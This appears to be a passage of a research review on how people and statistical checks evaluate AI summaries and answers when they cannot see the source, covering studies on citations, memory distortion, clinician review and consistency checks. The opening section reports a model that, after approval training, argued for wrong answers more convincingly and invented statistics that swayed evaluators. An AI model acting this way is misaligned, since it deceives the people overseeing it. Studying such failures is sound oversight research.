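Training made the QuALITY model better at arguing for wrong answers. Before training, it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, and readers noticed. After training, it kept to one answer. Both versions invented evidence, but the trained one did it more convincingly. In an argument about open-access publishing, it made up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. A quotation checker like the one in Khan and colleagues' debates would have flagged invented quotations, but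 not the genuine fragments the model picked to support wrong answers.

The programs written after training were harder to read, so the students depended more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of those tests. In one example, the program written after training passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The program written before training passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

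Training that rewarded correct answers instead of approval misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward caused the problem, not the training method itself. But in 2025 Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reviewed the published code and argued that bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one experiment, they did not find the effect. The study is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary training than its figures suggest, but it is better evidence about readers, who approved most of the wrong answers when the arguments were good enough, even with the passage in front of them.

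Both models had about seven billion parameters and are far weaker than current ones. Results with somewhat stronger models are mixed, as in the consultancy experiments with GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo. A current model makes fewer mistakes that people could approve, but it can probably argue for its mistakes more convincingly.

### Confident wording

The arguments in Wen and colleagues' experiment changed in several ways at once. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) isolated the effect of one such change, tone. Their models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some models were told to sound cautious and uncertain, and others to sound authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers who didn't know about these instructions marked each output for errors. They could see the request, so they could check a summary against the original article.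 For facts about the world, they had to rely on what they knew or could look up.

Hosking and colleagues also annotated 300 examples themselves for each type of error, to estimate the true rates. The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and fewer places where an output misrepresented the request. The shortfall was larger for assertive outputs than for cautious ones.

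The cautious tone misled crowdworkers, who reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in outputs written without any instruction about tone. The researchers found fewer errors in the cautious outputs, which tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

The expert labels came from the people who had proposed the hypothesis, which is a weakness, and all the models are now old. But the finding is relevant to summaries that lose a qualification. When a tool turns a doctor's guess about a contusion into a definite diagnosis, the error itself makes the sentence more assertive, so readers may be less likely to check it.

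Overall ratings make such errors even harder to notice. In a separate test on 900 outputs, one group of crowdworkers marked errors and another scored quality from 1 to 5. Refusals to answer lowered the quality score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. Quality scores also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), though good answers may sound more confident. A company's user star ratings could therefore rise without its tool's summaries becoming more faithful.

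### Citations and summaries that sway readers

A citation suggests that a claim can be checked, but a reader can count citations without opening any. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with more than 12,000 votes from people who had asked a question of their own and received two anonymous answers based on web searches. Voters could see both answers and their citations, and could in principle read the cited web pages, but they could also vote without doing so.

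Answers with more citations won more votes. To find out whether the citations had to be good, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model compare each claim with the page cited for it in about 800 conversations. They then estimated how each kind of citation was associated with winning.

| Cited page | Association with winning the vote |
|---|---|
| Supports the claim | 0.29 |
| Is irrelevant to the claim | 0.27 |
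| Contradicts the claim | Not statistically significant |

On this scale, 0 means no association. A value of 0.29 means that the odds of winning were about a third higher for each standardised unit of extra citations. The increase was almost as large for irrelevant citations. Citations that contradicted the claims they were attached to did not reliably reduce an answer's votes.

These are correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. Answers with many citations may be better in other ways, and voters also favoured longer answers. Some of the "irrelevant" pages were on the right topic, and the model had only inferred slightly too much from them. The votes show which answer people liked, but not which one they thought was accurate. Still, someone evaluating a summary of a confidential file is in a worse position than these voters. If the summary cites page 212, the evaluator can't open that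 page and has only the presence of the citation to go on.

People may not notice which source influences them. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants could read both an AI summary and the user reviews. They ranked the summaries as less influential than the reviews and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. But the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as their rankings indicated. A warning not to trust AI might do little, since participants already thought they didn't trust it much. The researchers suggest showing people afterwards which source had influenced them.

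People who see only a summary cannot correct for a shift in emphasis. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes a University of California, San Diego study in which people who read an AI summary of product reviews said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time, compared with 52.3% for people who read the original reviews. The summary readers had no way to know that their decisions differed by 31 points from the other group's. The study did not ask them to look for errors, so it measures how far a summary can sway people who haven't seen the original reviews, not how well they detect a slant.

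### Reviewers who remember the event

Many reviewers are only partly informed because they had the context earlier and now rely on their memory of it. For example, a doctor signs a note hours after the consultation, a police officer edits a report on an incident from the day before, or someone who attended a meeting approves the minutes.

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested how an AI summary affects that memory. They first asked two consumer AI systems for factual, neutral summaries of two nearly identical animated clips. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the 25-second scene shows a red car turning at a junction and hitting a pedestrian, who falls, gets up and walks over to the driver. All 20 summaries contained errors, and 19 left out the collision. An evaluator who hadn't seen the clips could read one of those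 19 summaries, notice nothing odd and not suspect an accident.

Sim and colleagues then showed the film of the accident to about 330 people. The Taiwanese news service 商傳媒 gives the details in *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶 喬治城大學研究示警法律應用風險* (2026). Between 24 and 48 hours after watching, each person read either an accurate or a misleading summary, then took a memory test. They could not rewatch the film. Of those who had read an accurate summary, 83.6% remembered a key detail correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one. The effect was no smaller when people knew that an AI had written the summary, were familiar with AI, or distrusted it.

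Part of the 39-point difference may come from the accurate summary refreshing a fading memory, so people who read no summary might have scored somewhere between the two groups. The figures also concern a detail that the misleading summary got wrong, whereas the most striking fault in the AI summaries was an omission. It may be harder to persuade people who watched a car hit a pedestrian that nothing happened than to mislead them about a detail of the scene.

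The result matters because organisations often treat a reviewer who was present as an informed evaluator, and so take an officer's approval as confirmation of the report. If reading the draft changes what the officer remembers, the officer's memory will match the draft even where the draft is wrong. The officer will then approve the error in good faith, and nobody relying on the signature can tell. A recording doesn't change in this way, so checking the draft against one is much more reliable than checking it against memory. Where there is no recording, the reviewer could write down the main points from memory before opening the draft.

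In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 participants read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident, rather than watch a film, and then read an AI-generated police report on it 24 hours later. Errors in the report distorted participants' memory and perception of the incident. In a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), the same researchers state that two safeguards, one of which was actively reviewing the report, gave partial protection, so people who review a report can still be influenced by its errors.

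Questioning the tool about the event could make a person's memory of it less accurate. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot slipped small falsehoods into a conversation. People formed more false memories and remembered less of what was correct. According to the MIT Media Lab, a chatbot that did this caused more false recollections than misinformation in ordinary text. The lab's researchers planted the falsehoods on purpose, so the experiment does not show how often an ordinary tool would have this effect.

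### Doctors checking discharge summaries

In October 2026, reports that doctors miss errors in AI-written discharge summaries drew on a trial in one children's emergency department. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes the trial's design and main results, which the researchers had posted as a preprint on medRxiv. They randomly assigned 153 children to discharge documents that either staff assembled from standard templates or an AI model drafted on the hospital's own computers. Clinicians reviewed and signed the drafts. The analysis covered 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

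These clinicians could consult the child's chart, so they were, at least in principle, informed evaluators. They caught some kinds of error more often than others.

| Error in the AI draft | Number | Corrected before signing | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition that the chart did not support | 22 | 18 | 82% |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 | 27% |

There were only 22 errors of each kind, so chance could have shifted both rates considerably. The 95% intervals are 61% to 93% for the additions and 13% to 48% for the abbreviations. They don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The clinicians corrected 24 of the 44 errors overall, or 55%, but that figure doesn't show the difference between the two kinds.

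A likely reason is that an invented finding stands out to someone who knows the case, while a wrongly expanded abbreviation corresponds to something in the chart. Suppose a chart contains "MS", which can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate, and the draft spells out the wrong one. A clinician who checks the chart may see "MS" and think it matches the draft. An evaluator who can't see the chart is even less likely to catch the error, because the draft contains only the expanded term.

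Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but Yesil points out that counting edits gives no information about the errors that remain. A manager who counted edits might have thought the clinicians had checked the drafts thoroughly. Yesil recommends comparing the unedited drafts with the signed versions. Someone also has to compare both with the chart, because an error the clinician missed appears in both versions.

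The missed errors did little measurable harm. Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final medical records as seriously consequential, and families understood the discharge information about equally well in both groups. But the trial was small and didn't follow the children's health after discharge, so it could easily have missed a rare serious error.

Editing can also remove correct material. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, summarises a study from a South Korean hospital in which six emergency doctors wrote notes for 50 cases. Their notes scored higher for correctness when they edited an AI draft than when they wrote alone (4.38 versus 4.20 out of 5), but the edited notes scored lower for completeness than the untouched drafts (4.23 versus 4.34). The doctors apparently cut details that the raters wanted to keep. The difference is small, but it is a reason to check both the AI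 draft and the human edit for omissions.

### Errors that readers do catch

People are sometimes good at spotting errors in AI output. The clinicians removed four out of five unsupported additions, a common fault in AI summaries. Wen and colleagues' students rejected about 70% of the wrong programs the model wrote before its approval training. They could run the code, so they didn't have to judge it by its appearance.

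Gross mismatches are the easiest errors to detect. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a pair of outputs in which one did not answer the request. The crowdworkers rated that output lower more than 97% of the time. They succeeded because they could see the request. An evaluator who could not see it might miss even this kind of error, because a fluent summary of the wrong article reads as well as a summary of the right one.

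In the same test, crowdworkers also marked the mismatched outputs as less factual and more self-contradictory, though neither property depends on the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression first and let it influence how they judge each kind of error. A blind evaluator, whose first impression comes entirely from the writing, may therefore answer a checklist's separate questions less independently than it seems.

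### Aids to checking

Critiques written by an AI model have helped people find flaws in a text when they could see its source. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues had people look for flaws in summaries of passages they could read. People found about 50% more flaws with a model's critiques than they found alone. Other people had written some of the summaries to mislead. Wen and colleagues single out this study because most tests of such aids do not include subtle, misleading errors.

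A critique can also be wrong. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticise computer code. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. Their main contribution was therefore to filter out false complaints. A person needs the code or the source to do this, so a blind evaluator who reads a critique of a clinical note cannot tell a real complaint from an invented one.

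Highlighting has worked less well. In *HoT* (2025), Tin Nguyen, Logan Bolton and colleagues had models mark the facts in a question and the parts of the answer that relied on them. This helped people with little time recognise correct answers faster and more accurately, but also made them more likely to accept wrong ones. The highlights made answers look well supported, much as irrelevant citations may have done for voters in Search Arena.

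Well-chosen extracts from the source have a better record, as the QuALITY experiments with short passages and verified quotations showed. A tool could link each sentence of a summary to the passage behind it, so that a reader checks a few lines instead of the whole file. These links would help readers catch additions, which have no passage to link to. They would help less with wrongly expanded abbreviations, because the link would lead to the right place in the chart and the reader would still have to notice the mistake. They would not reveal an omission such as the missing collision.

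## Statistical checks that compare outputs with one another

An evaluator who can't read the context may still be able to compare several outputs written from it. For example, a hospital could run its note-writing tool ten times on one recorded consultation and give an outside auditor the ten notes without the recording. If two notes give different doses for the same prescription, the auditor knows that at least one of them is wrong.

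Kumar and colleagues found that checking a single output for self-contradiction misses most errors. A second output written from the same context may contradict those errors, but someone has to run the tool on that context for each output, so these checks are impossible once the context is gone.

### Checking a text against further samples

A language model chooses its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much its answers vary. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used this variation to look for invented facts. They reasoned that a model will repeat a fact it has learned, but will tend to invent a different detail each time it has to guess. The most accurate version of their method has four steps:

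1. Generate the text to check, at temperature 0.
2. Generate 20 more texts from the same prompt, at temperature 1.
3. For each sentence of the first text, ask a language model whether each of the 20 samples supports it. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5.
4. Average the 20 values. A sentence that scores 0.9 has almost no support in the samples and is probably invented.

Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and annotators found only 27% of the sentences fully accurate. The method's average score for a passage correlated with the annotators' ratings at 0.78. When the checking model used the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the samples, the correlation was 0.86.

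The second figure is a rough baseline for checking with full information, because it used the real paragraph, and checking with the samples came fairly close to it. The samples were less useful for finding wholly invented sentences in partly accurate passages. Average precision was 0.53 with the samples and 0.65 with the real paragraph, compared with 0.30 for guessing.

### Grouping answers by meaning

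*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning rather than wording. The evaluator asks the question several times, groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which a language model can judge.

Suppose an auditor asks a tool ten times what daily dose of a drug a patient's record gives. "5 mg a day" and "a daily dose of 5 mg" go into one group. If p is the share of answers in a group, then

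semantic entropy = sum over groups of p × log₂(1/p)

| Meaning of the answer | Answers | p | p × log₂(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mg a day | 5 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 10 mg a day | 3 | 0.3 | 0.521 |
| The record gives no dose | 2 | 0.2 | 0.464 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.485 |

The entropy is 1.485 bits. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed, 0.47 if nine agreed and one differed, and 3.32 if all ten were different. An auditor who flags anything above 1 bit would have someone look up this dose. The entropy doesn't show which answer is right, and the dose in the record might well be 10 mg.

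In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten answers to each question. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. This probability, known as AUROC, was 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording, where 0.5 is chance. Their main version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, but simple counting, as in the table, worked about as well.

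Neither study tested whether outputs were faithful to a supplied context. GPT-3 wrote its passages from memory, and Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that came with some of their question sets because models given them made too few mistakes to study. A tool that works from a file may make different errors, such as overlooking a line, and those errors may vary less from one run to the next.

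Summaries are also harder to compare than short answers, because two sound summaries of the same file can cover different facts. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and put those questions to the original model. An auditor could do the same only if the operator let the tool answer questions about the hidden file. Differences in precision can also cause false alarms. In one example, some answers gave the launch of a television service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer.

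### Errors that a model repeats

If a tool misreads the record the same way every time, all ten answers agree and the entropy is 0. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and claim to detect only arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats each time it is asked the same question. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones. Using a larger model therefore mainly removes errors that sampling could have caught.

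Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is about as good as guessing or worse. This follows almost directly from the definition, since an answer that never varies has an entropy near 0. But other methods also did worse on self-consistent errors, including classifiers trained on the model's internal activity.

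A model's repeated answers to a question can agree with one another and still often be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computing course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1 model's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. In a smaller test with Claude Opus 4.7, the samples agreed this strongly on 88% of questions, and 36% of those majority answers were wrong. A few of the questions may have faulty answer keys, which would make these error rates too high.

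Agreement still had some value, since its rank correlation with correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across Ding's twelve main comparisons. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) reports a similar limit for several other detection methods, whose scores were more closely related to whether a model repeated its answer than to whether the answer was right.

### Scoring by shared information

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, compare outputs in a different way. A language model, the critic, reads two outputs and decides whether they come from the same source, which it never sees. Some pairs do come from the same source, and the others are shuffled pairs from different sources. The score is

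score = share of same-source pairs recognised + share of shuffled pairs recognised − 1

If the critic recognises 90 of 100 same-source pairs and 80 of 100 shuffled pairs, the score is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1, or 0.7. If a tool wrote "the patient attended and received advice" after every consultation, the critic could only guess, and the score would be about 0. The score equals twice the critic's balanced accuracy minus 1, but this is its accuracy at matching outputs, not at finding faults in them.

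The method belongs to peer prediction, a family of techniques that score people's reports against other people's reports when nobody can check the facts. Suppose two teachers grade the same essays and nobody knows the right grades. If the school pays them for agreeing, they can collect the money by giving every essay a B. A better scheme takes how often they agree on the same essay and subtracts how often their grades match on different essays, so teachers who always give a B earn nothing. Robertson and Koyejo's score uses the shuffled pairs to make the same correction.

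The theoretical guarantee is that a writer can't score higher, on average, than by reporting everything honestly. This follows from the data-processing inequality, by which altering an output without going back to the source can't increase the information it shares with another output.

This guarantee requires that the writer not coordinate with whoever wrote the other output, and that it only transform what it took from the source, without adding material chosen to match the other output. The guarantee applies to the true amount of shared information, but the critic's score is only a lower bound on that amount. Robertson and Koyejo also assume that shared information correlates with quality, which they treat as something to test in each field.

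They tested the score on ten datasets of translations, summaries and reviews of scientific papers. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 30 versions of each output under different instructions, some to work faithfully or change only the style, and others to introduce distortions or make minimal effort. The same model then acted as the critic.

The researchers measured how often a pair of faithful outputs scored higher than a pair with one faithful and one distorted or careless output. Chance would give 0.5. On the nine translation and summary datasets, the statistical check achieved 0.70 to 0.77, and an ordinary AI judge that could see the source achieved 0.65 to 0.74. But the judge's instructions covered helpfulness, depth and creativity as well as accuracy, so a judge looking only for unfaithful statements might have done better.

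In a further test on one summary dataset, Robertson and Koyejo added padding, odd capital letters and other surface patterns to the outputs. The score stayed between 0.71 and 0.76, while the score of the judge that was given the source fell as low as 0.54.

The averages for particular kinds of output show where the method fails.

| Output | Average score, news summaries | Average score, paper reviews |
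|---|---|---|
| Faithful, by the model | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Written by people | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Facts or results subtly altered | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| Hints of a conspiracy added | 0.62 | Not tested |
| Minimal effort | 0.39 | 0.89 |

News summaries with altered facts scored much lower than faithful ones. But summaries that hinted at hidden agendas absent from the article scored almost as high as summaries written by people, probably because most of their content still matched other summaries. In the paper reviews, altering the results hardly changed the score, and genuine reviews written by people scored lower than the altered ones. On that dataset, the method was barely better than chance at telling the pairs apart (0.54).

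Robertson and Koyejo did not test a writer who packs an output with details from the source just to increase the overlap. Such a writer could raise the score while making the summary worse. The researchers also planted the faults in individual outputs, so the experiments don't show what happens when every output has the same fault.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) used another form of peer prediction to compare three sizes of Llama model in 85 subject areas. Larger models received higher scores, and scores rose with accuracy. This supports using peer prediction to rank models, but an auditor can't determine from a model's rank whether a particular summary is sound.

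### Agreement and common causes

The main objection to all these methods is that agreement shows only that the outputs have a common cause, which may be the context or the model. In the essay example, two teachers who both graded by length would agree when grading the same essay and differ when grading different ones, so they would earn the full reward without judging quality. Two outputs from one model can likewise share a slant or leave out the same fact.

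In Sim, Eiger and Kohno's experiment, 19 of 20 AI summaries of the car accident left out the collision. If an evaluator compared the summaries by the SelfCheckGPT method, a sentence about the collision in the remaining summary would have no support in the other 19. The method would flag the most important true statement as a likely invention and pass the summaries that omitted it.

Karkehabadi and colleagues look for omissions by changing one fact in the source, keeping the summary the same and measuring the drop in the probability that a language model assigns to the summary. The drop should be larger for a summary that covers the fact than for one that omits it. This method can detect an omission that every summary shares, but it requires the source.

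Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, prove a version of the objection for two models that judge pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept one claim and reject the other, their verdicts are the same whether both are right or both are wrong. Collecting more unlabelled verdicts can't show whether the models are right without some assumption about which claims are true.

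### Using different models

One way to answer the objection is to compare outputs from different models, which may have different tendencies. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) reports that methods based on a single model's consistency were already close to their limit, and that adding a second model improved on them. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had made a self-consistent error.

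In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) took two answers from each of five small models instead of ten from one. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent with itself, wrong answers differed more from the other models' answers than right ones did. Comparing models therefore caught some errors that sampling one model repeatedly would miss. It worked best on questions with one correct answer, and a request for a summary rarely has one.

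Other studies found much more overlap between models' errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one item. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same errors as each other.

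The question format probably explains part of the difference between 9.6% and 87%. A multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, but a model that writes its own answer can be wrong in many ways. Tan and colleagues also counted an overlap only if the second model repeated the mistake consistently. Invented details in a summary may resemble written answers, so a second model could often expose them. Omissions are more like multiple choice, because there is only one way to leave out a fact.

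Models tend to select the same material. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compared the sentences that models and human readers picked from documents. In a typical document, each model and each reader picked 14 of 70 sentences. Two readers had 4.1 sentences in common and two models had 8.7, while random choice would give 2.8. After adjustment for sentence position and length, agreement between two models from 2026 was about three times as high as between two from 2024. This overlap makes a second model's summary a weak check for facts that the first left out, though it isn't evidence of error, since both models may have picked the important sentences.

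Gorbett and colleagues give a formula that shows how much a more independent second model can help. If two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

share of false claims both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 1% of false claims. With an error correlation of 0.26 they would both accept 3.3%, and with a correlation of 0.36, 4.2%.

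Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations as averages, one over pairs from the same model family and the other over pairs from different families. They tested 15 open models, using simple classifiers that read a true-or-false verdict from each model's internal activity. Both models in a pair accepted the same false claim in 9.8% of cases when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family (8.9% against 8.4%). A more accurate second model may therefore help more than one from a different company. Using another company's model also means showing it the context, which confidentiality may forbid.

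### Asking different questions

Another reply is to vary the question and see whether the answer changes with the wording. In Ding's tests, reordering the multiple-choice options exposed some false confidence. GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer across the different orders on only 56% of 48 questions.

Rewording open-ended questions has had less effect. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested 42 models on 30 requests and their paraphrases. The average similarity between answers, where 1 means the same content, was 0.82 for the same wording and 0.78 for different wordings. This suggests that paraphrasing alone won't change many of the errors a model repeats.

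An evaluator can detect some errors without an answer key by asking a model about opposite claims. A model that accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. Gorbett and colleagues use the frequency of such cases as a minimum estimate of how often two models accept the same false claim. On three of their datasets, after they corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes", this minimum accounted for between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted.

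An auditor could ask a tool whether a hidden record mentions a drug allergy, and later ask whether it mentions none. Two "yes" answers would contradict each other, which would justify having someone open the record. But a tool that had overlooked the allergy could answer "no" and then "yes", and those answers would be consistent but wrong. Training a model to answer opposite questions consistently would make this check less useful, because the remaining errors would rarely produce a contradiction.

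## Tests on substitute data that the evaluator can read

Because agreement among outputs can't replace a comparison with the context, an evaluator who may not read the real context can run the same tool on texts that outsiders may read and have informed people compare the outputs with those texts. The evaluator then assumes that the tool makes errors at about the same rate on the hidden texts.

The substitute data can be public, donated or invented. For example, a hospital that can't release its recordings could hire actors to perform 200 consultations, run its note-writing tool on them and ask outside doctors to compare the notes with the recordings. If the doctors find a serious error in 6% of the notes, then 6% is a first estimate of the rate in real notes, though it doesn't show which of those notes are wrong.

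### Invented conversations for Clio

Anthropic built Clio to study how people use its chatbot, Claude, without analysts reading their conversations. An AI model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description and arranges the groups into a hierarchy (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). The analyst sees the titles, descriptions and statistics, so a wrong summary would be very hard to notice.

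The researchers tested the whole system on made-up conversations whose topics they knew. They chose 20 broad topics, such as financial planning, and had Claude write narrower topics under each one, then user requests, then replies. This produced 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. Clio summarised and grouped them without being given the topics, then matched each group to one of the 20. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy varied little by language, at 95.4% in English, 94.2% in Mandarin, 93.9% in Arabic and 92.7% in Georgian.

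Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects. Tamkin and colleagues think Claude was evasive both when it processed these conversations and when it wrote them, which made the test data worse. Some of the 18 harmful topics, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice, also overlapped. Part of the drop may therefore come from the test data rather than from Clio.

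For the separate stages, the researchers relied on staff who were allowed to read real conversations.

| Stage | What the staff checked | Accurate, ordinary conversations | Accurate, conversations flagged as possibly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Whether the summary reflects the conversation | 93% | 98% |
| Grouping | Whether the title fits the group | 99% | 96% |
| Hierarchy | Whether the higher-level title fits its contents | 95% | 99% |

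The main fault in the summaries was that they sometimes left out some of the user's requests when a long conversation covered several topics. Each invented conversation grew out of one narrow topic, so the invented conversations would rarely have exposed this fault.

The 94% also measures only whether a conversation ended up under the right broad topic. A summary that turned a tentative diagnosis into a definite one would still count as correct if Clio filed it under health. When Clio generated its own broad categories, it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". An analyst who saw only that title probably wouldn't guess that the category included geopolitics.

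### ChatGPT messages that no researcher read

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified about 1.1 million messages without any researcher reading them. Software removed personal information, and OpenAI's models then labelled each message in five ways:

- whether it was related to paid work;
- whether the user was asking for information, requesting a piece of work or just expressing something;
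- its topic;
- the work activity it involved, from a US government list;
- whether the user seemed satisfied with the reply.

The models also saw up to ten earlier messages, because a message such as "10 more" means nothing on its own. By these labels, 73% of messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier.

To check the models' labels, the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of chats whose users had agreed to share them for research. People labelled a sample of these chats, and the researchers report that the human labels correlated highly with the models'. The labels mostly concern what a user intended, which nobody can observe directly, so the human labels are also guesses.

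Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critical blog post, points out that the sample had only 149 conversations and that the people often disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.46 on topic and 0.13 on satisfaction. These figures are values of kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two labellers agree on 82% of items and would agree on 17% by chance, kappa is (0.82 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17), or 0.78. A kappa of 0.13 means agreement is barely better than chance. When people disagree this much about the right label, their labels can't establish that a model is accurate. Human labels therefore give little support to Chatterji and colleagues' finding that good interactions were more than four times as common as bad ones by July 2025. The researchers also compared the satisfaction labels with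 users' own thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Outsiders can extend this test because the researchers published most of their prompts and the models' labels for 100,000 WildChat messages. The blog's author tried the work prompt on an invented conversation that was about work until a casual last message, and the model answered that it was not work. That answer is defensible because the prompt asks about the last message, but it shows how a prompt's wording can affect the published share of work messages.

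OpenAI has continued the series in a public dataset called Signals, which covers 100,000 messages a month from July 2024 to December 2025. It uses the same prompts, and again no researcher read the messages. OpenAI adds random noise to the published shares to protect individual messages. The noise is as likely to raise a share as to lower it, but a model that often mistakes personal messages for work raises the work share every month.

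### Conversations that users donated

Researchers outside the companies can ask users for their chats. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2026 paper with the same main title, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 paid participants in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They sorted the conversations by OpenAI's topic categories and used a separate classifier to label them as work, coursework or personal use.

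The September version of *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) also compares the work classifier's labels with human labels on 194 conversations. The labels matched in 88% of them, with a kappa of 0.82. Agreement ranged from 84% in Nigeria to 94% in India. The most common mistake, in 15 conversations, was to label a personal conversation as work. Even if every other mistake had lowered the share of conversations labelled as work, the classifier would still have overstated that share by about 3 percentage points in this sample.

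*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice* (2026) ran a similar check on 100 conversations from four countries. One of its authors labelled the purpose of health messages without seeing the model's labels and agreed with the model 82% of the time. Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories, such as general health information and a more specific category.

These results are more relevant to ordinary ChatGPT use than results from WildChat, but the donors were crowdworkers in four countries. Compared with ChatGPT users worldwide, they sought information more often (by 4 percentage points) and asked for technical help less often (by 5.5 points).

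### A verifier that sees only a released plan

Instead of testing a tool on other data, an organisation can release a protected extract of the hidden data and let the public check the output against that. Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, proposes such a scheme for summarising collections of complaints, reviews or conversations. It has five steps:

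1. The data holder uses separate material to fix a list of concepts, such as "incorrect information on credit reports".
2. Inside the protected system, software compares each record with the concepts and divides a weight of at most 1 among the closest ones, up to three in the main tests.
3. The software sums the weights for each concept, adds random noise and releases the largest totals, usually ten. This release is the plan.
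4. A language model writes a summary from the plan alone.
5. A public verifier checks the summary's concepts, figures, comparisons and rankings against the plan. If the summary fails, the model tries again, and after a fixed number of failures a template replaces it.

The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what the data holder releases. Neither the model nor the verifier sees a record, so the summary reveals nothing about the records beyond what the plan reveals.

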